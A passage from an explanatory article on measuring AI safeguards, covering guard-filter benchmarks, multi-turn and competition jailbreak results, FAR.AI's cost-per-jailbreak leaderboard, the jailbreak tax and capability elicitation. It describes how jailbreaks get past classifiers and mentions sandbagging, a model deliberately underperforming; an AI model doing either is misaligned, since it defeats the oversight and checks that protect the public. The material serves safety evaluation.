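A real drop remains after removing this effect, which takes some arithmetic on Young's totals. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It got 49 of the new prompts right, at most 10 of which were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts and between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. Its catch rate therefore fell from about 90% on the public prompts to between 29% and 36% on the new ones.

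The same calculation gives a very different result for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets, catching about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Nearly all of its apparent drop came from the different mix of prompts.

Even for Qwen3Guard, the drop doesn't prove contamination. Young acknowledges that a difference in style between the two sets could also explain it. The public prompts tended to state their purpose bluntly, while many of the new ones were disguised as business or research questions. Some of the new prompts were also hardly harmful. The study counts it as a miss when a filter allows a borderline prompt, but one of these is a question about which household chemicals one should never mix, which a filter is arguably right to allow.

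A better check for contamination is to produce all of a test's prompts by the same process and keep some of them private. Scale AI's test allows this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score was 14.09 on the public requests alone and 12.96 with the private ones added, and DeepSeek-R1's scores were 78.05 and 74.39. Both models came out before the public requests did, so the small differences suggest that the two halves are about equally hard. If a later model did much better on the public half, that would suggest contamination.

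Young proposes judging filters mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, with its score falling only from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a filter that guessed at random would show no drop. The Granite filter also blocked at least a quarter of the harmless prompts, and in about 11% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The catch rate on new prompts, reported next to the false-positive rate, would be a better basis for choosing a filter.

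### Other languages and other rules

Young's prompts were all in English, so a filter could have handled every one correctly and still failed in Burmese. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Many earlier tests had relied on machine translation alone, which often handles less widely used languages badly. For this test, speakers of these languages corrected the translations and wrote many new prompts about local subjects.

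Each filter's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful items it catches. The curve plots precision against recall as the blocking threshold changes, and a perfect filter scores 100. Filters lost 5.7 points on average when the same general prompts were translated from English into the regional languages. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. Losses varied widely between filters. Qwen3Guard lost only 3.5 points, while OpenAI's moderation service lost almost 10.

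Scores dropped much more, by about 36 points, on prompts asking for content that breaks local norms or taboos, and the drop was just as large in English. Translating a filter's training data wouldn't fix that, because the filter would still lack the local knowledge. But part of the drop may come from the scoring. These prompts included more ambiguous ones, which the researchers counted as safe. That lowers the share of harmful prompts, which is roughly the score a filter would get by guessing at random. Labellers also disagreed more on them. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others didn't, and more careful grading can't give such a prompt a single right answer.

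The study offers one possible reason why LlamaGuard-3-8B did so badly in Young's test. On general English prompts, the filter scored 93.9, among the best results. Tasawong and colleagues found that it performed best when it blocked anything it rated at least about 10% likely to be harmful, rather than the usual 50%. Young tested the filter at its default settings, so its poor result may be due as much to a badly chosen threshold as to a weak filter. The different prompts could also explain the gap. Either way, anyone installing such a filter should test it at the threshold they intend to use.

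### What a pass and a fail prove

Testers usually learn more from a failure than from a pass. If a chatbot helps someone posing as a 13-year-old plan a bombing in reply to ordinary messages, that version's safeguards don't reliably stop such a user, however well it handles the other requests on the list. The tester still has to check that the reply contains real help and that the system should have refused the request. The tester also has to say what failed. Young tested filters on their own, so the model behind a filter might still have refused a request that got past it.

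A pass shows that the system refused those requests, in that wording and language, when tested. The test is enough to catch an update that has broken the filters, or to reject a product that fails to refuse even plain harmful requests. But a system with a perfect score may still have a small failure rate, and a list of blunt requests can miss an answer like the one Grok 4 gave about sarin.

Passing a fixed test also gives little evidence of how a system handles a user who tries again. Both Knight and Young sent each request as a single message, so neither test covers a conversation that approaches its subject gradually. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (November 2026) described a new test with simulated children in which 41% of ChatGPT's replies were harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple ways around the safeguards.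 (The outlet attributes the test to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", apparently meaning CCDH.) Knight and colleagues also calculated that someone who took each of their harmful requests to whichever of the 26 models answered it most fully would have achieved a risk score of 89, even though the most cautious model scored only 14.

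## What does red-teaming show, and how is the result put into a number?

A fixed set of requests shows how a system answers someone's first attempt, while red-teaming can show what happens when they keep trying. Adaptive testing, in which each attempt builds on the system's last answer, is especially useful for this.

Red-teaming results are harder to compare than those of a fixed test, where the tester chooses how many requests to send and can report a percentage. A red team might work for a week and find one jailbreak, which doesn't by itself show whether the safeguards are strong. Testers have therefore tried to measure the effort a jailbreak takes, using hours of expert work, the results of open competitions, or dollars.

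### Why an attacker who adapts is harder to stop

A chatbot's replies can help an attacker choose what to try next, much as clicks can help someone open a combination lock. A lock with three dials of ten digits each may take 1,000 tries if someone can only test whole combinations, but 30 are enough if it clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit. Similarly, a flat refusal and a detailed answer with one step missing are both failed attacks, but they suggest different changes to the next attempt, and a fixed list of prompts makes no use of these clues.

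Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, sent about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks to 15 closed models from five developers. The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with single messages to nearly 25% with multi-message attacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from about 18% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude models were the best at refusing single-message attacks, but multi-message attacks still succeeded against them between 11% and 16% of the time.

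Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern, with lower attack success rates in the longer attacks than on single messages. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate of any model in the longer attacks, about 8%. This is odd because an attacker who can continue after a refusal should never do worse than one who has to stop. The two tests probably also used different requests or different criteria for success, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap for the other models either. Still, a buyer who ranked the models by their single-message scores would have got the order wrong.

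### What a result has to record

In Cisco's comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on cut the rate roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points, so a report that gives only the model's name would leave out a setting that affects the result.

The model version and the active safeguards matter just as much. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, lists when OpenAI supplied each version and describes which safeguards were active. With the separate biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A tester who named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have accurately reported a refusal rate close to zero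 or one of 100%.

Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly runs the same biology prompts on many models. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A red-team result should therefore include a date as well as a version.

The result also depends on what the red team counts as a success. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline because of controls that the US Department of Commerce imposed over a reported jailbreak. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and non-universal, of a kind that affects every deployed model, and didn't justify a recall. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. A red team would have recorded this jailbreak as a success if it counted any harmful answer,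 but not if it counted only universal jailbreaks.

A usable record (this one is invented) might read:

Two microbiologists, each with three years' experience of attacking chatbots, spent 40 hours apiece on version 2.1 in March, using ordinary paid accounts with all filters on. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it got usable answers to at least 15 of 20 questions. None of the 310 approaches they tried was universal, and the best got usable answers to 6 questions.

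The testers' skill, hours and access show which threat actors the result applies to. Two beginners with one afternoon would probably also have found nothing, even against poor safeguards. Recording failed attempts makes it possible to estimate a success rate, since ten jailbreaks from 20 approaches is a much higher rate than ten from 20,000. It also helps to record how far the best failed attempt got. If it had worked on 14 questions instead of 6, the testers would still have reported zero universal jailbreaks, but a developer would have good reason to worry that another 40 hours of testing might find one.

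### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its expert red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. To count as a success, the jailbreak must extract forbidden information with roughly the accuracy of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies explains that the focus is on universal jailbreaks because harmful projects take many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working.

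The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two jailbreaks were similarly effective, succeeding on 98% and 89% of requests, respectively.

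The Institute calls this a 40-fold increase in effort, but it compares a single time for each model, and luck plays a large part in any search. As a rough check, assume that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. Two searches against *equally* strong safeguards would then show a gap of 42 times or more in this direction with probability

1 / (1 + 42) ≈ 2.3%.

So the safeguards had probably improved. But on the same assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from barely above 1 to about 1,600, so the estimate of 40 is too imprecise to rely on heavily. The change in the kind of attack is better evidence, because a publicly known weakness was enough to get past the earlier model's safeguards but not the later one's.

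Other comparisons from the Institute show that the time needed to break a model's safeguards varies with the type of request and the model. Testers took five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes on a different kind of misuse. When they tested recent models from different companies on the same category of requests, one took 30 minutes to break and another took over ten times as long. By then, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

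Measuring safeguards in expert hours has an advantage, because a skilled person will use every clue the system gives. But expert hours are a poor estimate of how long an actual attacker would take. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, but that protects nobody once an expert posts the jailbreak online. The unit also changes over time. Davies points out that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so an expert who has spent seven hours breaking one model will presumably start the next with a better idea of where to look. If so, a model that takes seven hours to break next year will have stronger safeguards than one that took seven hours last year.

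### Open competitions and bounties

A company can also invite anyone to attack its system and pay those who succeed. This brings in more people and stranger ideas than a small team has. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 19 such competitions since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. In the newest competition, in November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

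An average break rate can hide large differences between participants. In one set of competition totals on the tracker, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. But only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The rate also depends on who takes part. If another 5,000 beginners had joined, it would have fallen without any change to the safeguards.

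A low rate per attempt is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attempt costs so little. Gray Swan's biological misuse test gives a 2.9% chance of a break within one attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If each attempt had the same chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

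At 2.9%, an attacker would have an even chance after about 24 attempts, and at 6.2% after 11. Real attempts aren't independent. An attack that failed once may well fail every time, which makes the true figure lower, while an attacker who learns from each failure pushes it up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker did find chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. (These are breaks and not universal jailbreaks, so someone with a long project might have to repeat the search at every step.)

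Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers and ranks some of their models.

When a bounty ends without a winner, the number of people who worked on it for a long time is more informative than the total hours. Anthropic ran a bounty in 2024 on a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. (Its public challenge in February 2025 did have winners.) Suppose that people put 1,500 hours into a hypothetical bounty and nobody finds a universal jailbreak. If success were equally likely in every hour, one could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,500, or one jailbreak per 500 hours. In the AI Security Institute's test, an expert needed only seven hours. But the 1,500 hours might come from 300 people who each gave up after five, before the point where the Institute's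 expert succeeded.

Comparing two versions avoids part of this problem, provided that similar people attack both. For example, Anthropic found that its later combined filter more than halved successful attacks. This shows that the new filter is better than the old one, but not how good either is.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Comparing companies' safeguards requires testing them all with the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard* and expressed the result in dollars. They tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the interfaces the companies sell to software developers.

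The team collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. Each attack is a template that can carry any harmful request. The team wrote 360 such requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber attacks.

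Half of the 360 requests make the harmful intent obvious, and the other half are technical questions that state no intent but whose answers have little legitimate use. The team also sent every request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered none of the 180 requests with obvious intent but answered 15 of the 180 technical ones at least once. The plain request for sarin had exposed the same gap in Grok 4 a year earlier, though it was much larger then. None of the other three models answered more than one of the 360 requests.

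Running all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests on four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team eliminated weak attacks early. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

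| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The counts include every attack that was universal in at least one domain. In the technical results, no attack was universal in biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results therefore don't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

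Biology seems to be the exception because companies put their filters there. When the team sent plain biology requests to Gemini, filters blocked 97% or more before the model produced anything. The filters blocked almost nothing in the other four domains, where the jailbreaks worked. Grok 4.5's filters stopped over 80% of plain biology requests. xAI had apparently improved these safeguards recently, since ten of the expert-guided attacks had been universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, and sometimes did worse.

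The grading may also have contributed to the zero in biology. Three automated graders had to agree that a reply was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, they wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology they missed a third. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48 successes, fewer than the 54 it needed. The miss rate for strong attacks may well be lower than in this mixed sample, and the ten successes against Grok 4.3 show that an attack could pass. But the counts in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

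### What 63 in 1,000 and none in 1,000 mean

Because the software drew the 1,000 attacks at random, simple statistics apply to them. On Grok 4.5, 63 of them were universal jailbreaks, so someone drawing attacks from the same toolkit would need on average

1,000 / 63 ≈ 16 attempts

to hit one. Allowing for chance, a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 20 to one in 12. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure is one in about 56.

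The red-teamer did far better. On Grok, 385 of the 500 attacks succeeded, so an attacker with the same knowledge would probably break it on the first attempt. On Gemini, 46% succeeded, about 26 times the random rate. The attacks reflect one person's judgement, so they don't show how an average expert would do. But they weren't tailored to a particular model, and Timm and colleagues expect that tailoring would find more.

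Expert guidance mostly strengthened attacks where random ones already worked. Across the ten combinations of five domains and two models, Grok and Gemini, the ranking of weak points was nearly the same for both kinds of attack, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that testers with little money can use an automatic search to decide where to send experts. The pattern may not hold for the two strongest models, where there was nothing to correlate.

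Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If a share p of all possible attacks in the toolkit works, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 random draws is (1 − p)^1000. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.

If n attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that means fewer than one attack in about 330 would succeed.

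The difference from Grok is real, since Grok's rate is at least sixteen times higher, but an upper bound of 0.3% is a weak absolute guarantee. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. FAR.AI's result is therefore compatible with the toolkit containing anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would have to run three million attacks without a success.

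The bound also applies only to random draws from this toolkit. The 500 failed expert-guided attacks are reassuring in a different way, because those attacks were much more effective against Grok and Gemini, but one can't add them to the 1,000 to claim a tighter bound.

### From a hit rate to a price

The leaderboard's figure of $58 for Grok is a simple average, what FAR.AI spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With 63 of them, that implies a total of roughly $3,700. An actual attacker would stop after finding one, and wouldn't run the whole search first. Timm and colleagues therefore built a more detailed model of what such a person would spend:

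cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack tested × attacks tested before one works × correction for near-copies

The attacker in this model tries each attack on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. An attack that survives goes through a longer test with 103 requests in all, enough to be fairly sure that it's reliable. The number of requests per attack is then

8 + (share of attacks that survive × 95).

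An example with invented values shows how much the quick check saves. A request costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks survive the check, one attack in 20 is universal, and the correction for near-copies is 2. Each attack takes 17.5 requests on average, so the search costs 17.5 × 20 × 2 × $0.05 = $35. If the attacker gave every attack the full test, the search would take 103 requests per attack and cost $206.

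The correction for near-copies is more debatable. It is meant to treat ten variations on one idea as a smaller weakness than ten different ideas, which makes sense for the developer, because a single fix might stop all ten variations. But someone drawing attacks at random will find one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. The correction therefore makes the price a better measure of how weak the safeguards are but a worse estimate of what this attacker would pay. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds together the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok, without addressing near-copies.

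With the detailed model, the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 ranges from $102 in chemistry to $206 for cyber attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it ranges from $307 to $581, again excluding biology, where the search found nothing. Cyber attacks are the most expensive of the four domains where Grok's safeguards failed, but by the simple average they were the cheapest, at $24. Because the change in accounting moved this price more than eightfold and reversed the order, the prices for single domains deserve little weight. The order of the models is more reliable. When the team varied the assumptions, Grok always remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two stayed far above both.

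The figure of over $14,000 is a lower bound. Where the search found nothing, the team couldn't use the model to estimate a cost, so it used the rule of three to calculate the lowest average cost compatible with finding nothing. This bound is $14,200 in every such case, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. If the team had run twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards.

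This affects the leaderboard's main claim, a gap of "over a hundredfold" between the weakest and strongest models. That figure compares a simple average for Grok with a lower bound from the detailed model for Claude and GPT. The detailed model, applied to all three, gives a gap of at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain. The gap is still large, and it could be much larger, because nobody knows how far above $14,200 the true cost is. A lucky attacker could still pay much less than the average. If 0.3% of attacks worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 attempts.

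### What the price leaves out

The prices cover only the fees for using the models. They leave out the skilled work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, the attacker's time, and the risk of getting caught. Someone who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents from one account would give the company many chances to notice and close it. Breaking Grok 4.5 may therefore cost an amateur working alone a good deal more than $58, though the public building blocks reduce the difference.

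For the strongest models, the error may go the other way, because FAR.AI left out adaptive methods. These are programs that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack, and they were too expensive to run at this scale. Some of FAR.AI's attacks include a follow-up message, but its wording is fixed and doesn't depend on the model's reply. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where prepared attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from the kind of test these models were most likely to pass.

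In Cisco's adaptive testing, researchers got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results of zero, because a few dangerous answers are much easier to get than a template that works on 54 of 72 requests, and Cisco may have tested other versions of the models. But a person with one specific question needs only that answer, so FAR.AI's price doesn't apply to them.

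FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Its graders looked for specific and usable detail, so a confident but wrong procedure could pass. The team argues that this wouldn't change the ranking because the difference in the number of jailbreaks is so large, and cites research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models noticeably worse at their tasks. That seems right for the ranking, but it's still unclear how much real help $58 would buy. Whether $14,000 is enough to deter anyone depends on the harm and the attacker.

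### The Minimal Standard as a pass mark

FAR.AI turned the same attacks into a test that a model can pass or fail. Version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet this standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no violation in the attacks FAR.AI ran, though a sample of attacks cannot prove that a model passes.

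A failure is informative because most of the techniques are public and the search needs no expert, so the developer can't plausibly blame an unusually gifted attacker. A pass shows that the system resists known, low-effort attacks, but it gives little information about how the system would hold up against attackers who adapt.

The standard could also lose its value if developers learn the test. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report so that they could fix the weaknesses. That was responsible, but a company might block only the exact attacks that worked and leave similar ones open. If FAR.AI then reran the same 1,500 attacks, the safeguards would look better than they are, just as a filter does when its developer has trained it on the test prompts. To check for this, the team could use the toolkit to draw another 1,000 attacks at random from the same building blocks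 and compare the two results. If the old attacks all failed and 50 of the new ones worked, the company would have blocked the known attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

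## How can a tester tell a blocked capability from a missing one?

When a chatbot gives a red team nothing useful, its safeguards may have blocked the answer, or the model may have been unable to do the task. The testers may also have written a poor prompt, or the model may have deliberately done the task badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The failed answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. If the model was too weak, the developer still doesn't know whether the filters work, and may find out only after putting a stronger model behind them.

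### Subtracting one score from another

A tester can start by trying the same task on a helpful-only model, a version that developers can make without refusal training or filters. If that version also fails, the safeguards probably didn't cause the product's failure.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do something, so the tester also has to elicit its best performance. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several ways to do this: rewriting the prompt, adjusting settings such as output randomness, training the model further on similar tasks, or giving it tools and software that queries it repeatedly. The tester then gives the guarded product the same tools and number of attempts, along with the best known jailbreak, and compares the two scores.

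Here are invented results for two models that each tried the same 100 harmful tasks:

| Test | Tasks completed by model A | Tasks completed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Product, plain requests | 3 | 3 |
| Helpful-only model, plain requests | 40 | 5 |
| Helpful-only model, tools and ten attempts | 70 | 8 |
| Product, tools, ten attempts and the best jailbreak | 20 | 6 |

With plain requests, the two products look equally safe. But model A can complete 70 of the tasks when nothing holds it back, and model B only 8. The safeguards deserve credit only for the difference that remains when the testers try equally hard on both versions:

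model A: 70 − 20 = 50 tasks

model B: 8 − 6 = 2 tasks

Model A's safeguards should be credited with 50 tasks, not the 67 found by subtracting the first row from the third, because the model does the other 17 once somebody makes an effort. For model B, a difference of two tasks in 100 could easily be chance. Its safeguards may be excellent, but this test can't show it, so they remain nominal. To test them properly, the developer would have to choose tasks that model B can do or put the same filters in front of a stronger model.

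Elicitation can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Testers who perfect their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score will overestimate the model, so the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Underestimates are harder to rule out. The Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor might. Model A's 70 and its product's 20 are therefore minimums, and a better attacker might raise either one.

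### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, has the same weights but adds classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When one of them fires in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For customers who connect their own software, the default is to block the request. (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for their successors, released in September.)

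Mythos 5 still has its refusal training, so it isn't a helpful-only model. Comparing it with Fable 5 shows the effect of the extra classifiers but not of the other safeguards. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version for some of its biology tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original pair gives no scores for Fable 5 on hacking benchmarks. It explains that the classifiers fired consistently on these tests, which makes Fable 5's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. If so, one can estimate what the classifiers removed by comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8:

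| Hacking test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for flaws in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| Stages completed in exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

The classifiers removed nearly all of the model's ability to exploit Firefox but hardly any of its ability to reproduce known flaws, because the fallback model is almost as good at that. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, so a user might be able to do less with the product than the table indicates.

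The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. On the V8 test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. By then the stronger model had done some of the work. Outsiders can't tell how much that helped without Fable 5's actual scores.

The requests in these benchmarks are also undisguised. Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks to test the classifiers against an attacker. Models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete the tasks, so a failure would point to a block rather than a lack of skill. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns per attempt and could go back and try again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 57% and Fable 5 only 5%. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for Mythos 5, but that model is much better at hacking, so it would presumably have completed at least 73% without the classifiers.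 That would mean the classifiers lowered the completion rate by at least 68 points.

That figure applies to this automated attacker, and skilled people got further. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack out of Fable 5, but it couldn't reliably get a complete one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak and then got a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

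The classifiers made no measurable difference outside the subjects they cover. On a broad set of harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time. A tester who used only this set would have concluded that the extra safeguards do nothing.

Comparing the two models also shows how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench, a test of everyday coding and command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. The classifiers redirected 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. Yet Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of the requests in Anthropic's set of harmless but sensitive ones, which evidently didn't resemble the technical work that triggered the classifiers.

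### When a jailbroken model gives worse answers

A model may answer less well after a jailbreak than it would without safeguards. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or bury it among other instructions, so the model has to work out the question before it can answer. A tester who counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success will miss the resulting mistakes.

This loss is hard to measure with real weapons questions, because few people can judge the answers and it would be dangerous to try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, instead took ordinary maths and biology questions and made models refuse them, through instructions or extra training. In another version, they reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs, which set off a model's existing refusals. They checked each one against a matching problem about things like unicorns, to make sure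 that the odd wording hadn't made the sum harder. They then jailbroke the models, marked the answers and calculated

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy without safeguards.

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak worked. If a model gets 90% right without safeguards and 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax, or the proportion of accuracy lost, is one half, even if the model no longer refuses anything. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%. The tax could differ widely even between jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often.

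Those were mostly Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on newer Claude models, using five sets of science questions and keeping the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The strongest attack cost Opus 4.6 just 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, that attack got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time on each of the three models they protected. (Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying the same technique on safeguards like Fable 5's, which were for hacking, and found no universal jailbreak.)

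The researchers work at Anthropic, which would have benefited from the opposite result, so their finding is easier to believe. They recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. The finding also supports FAR.AI's assumption that its jailbreaks left capable models about as useful as before.

The loss may still be large on harder work. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12% on those that needed mainly recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because guessing among four options scores 25%. A model that drops from 85% to 55% loses 35% of its accuracy but half of its advantage over guessing.

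In the invented example, imagine that the jailbroken model A answered 60 of the 100 tasks but that only 20 of its answers worked. A tester who counted replies would conclude that the safeguards had removed only 10 of the 70 tasks. Counting working answers gives 50, but blocking doesn't account for all of them. If the 60 tasks were typical, a model that normally succeeds 70% of the time would have completed

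60 × 0.7 = 42.

So the safeguards blocked about 28 tasks, and the model failed another 22 because the jailbreak lowered the quality of its answers. The developer can't count on those 22 failures, since an attacker with a jailbreak that didn't lower quality would get the model to complete those tasks.

### A laboratory trial without the filters

Even a correct answer may not help someone with no laboratory experience, so testers have to observe people using a model to find out what they can do with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble building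 a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish them.

Hong and colleagues ran the models without safety classifiers, so filters can't explain why their trial found no measurable uplift on its main measure. Switching off classifiers doesn't remove trained refusals, but these probably mattered little for such standard laboratory work. If the same trial had used filtered products and found the same 5.2%, a developer might easily have wrongly credited the filters with stopping the novices.

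Only nine people finished, however, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that a trial like theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using an analysis devised after the trial that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

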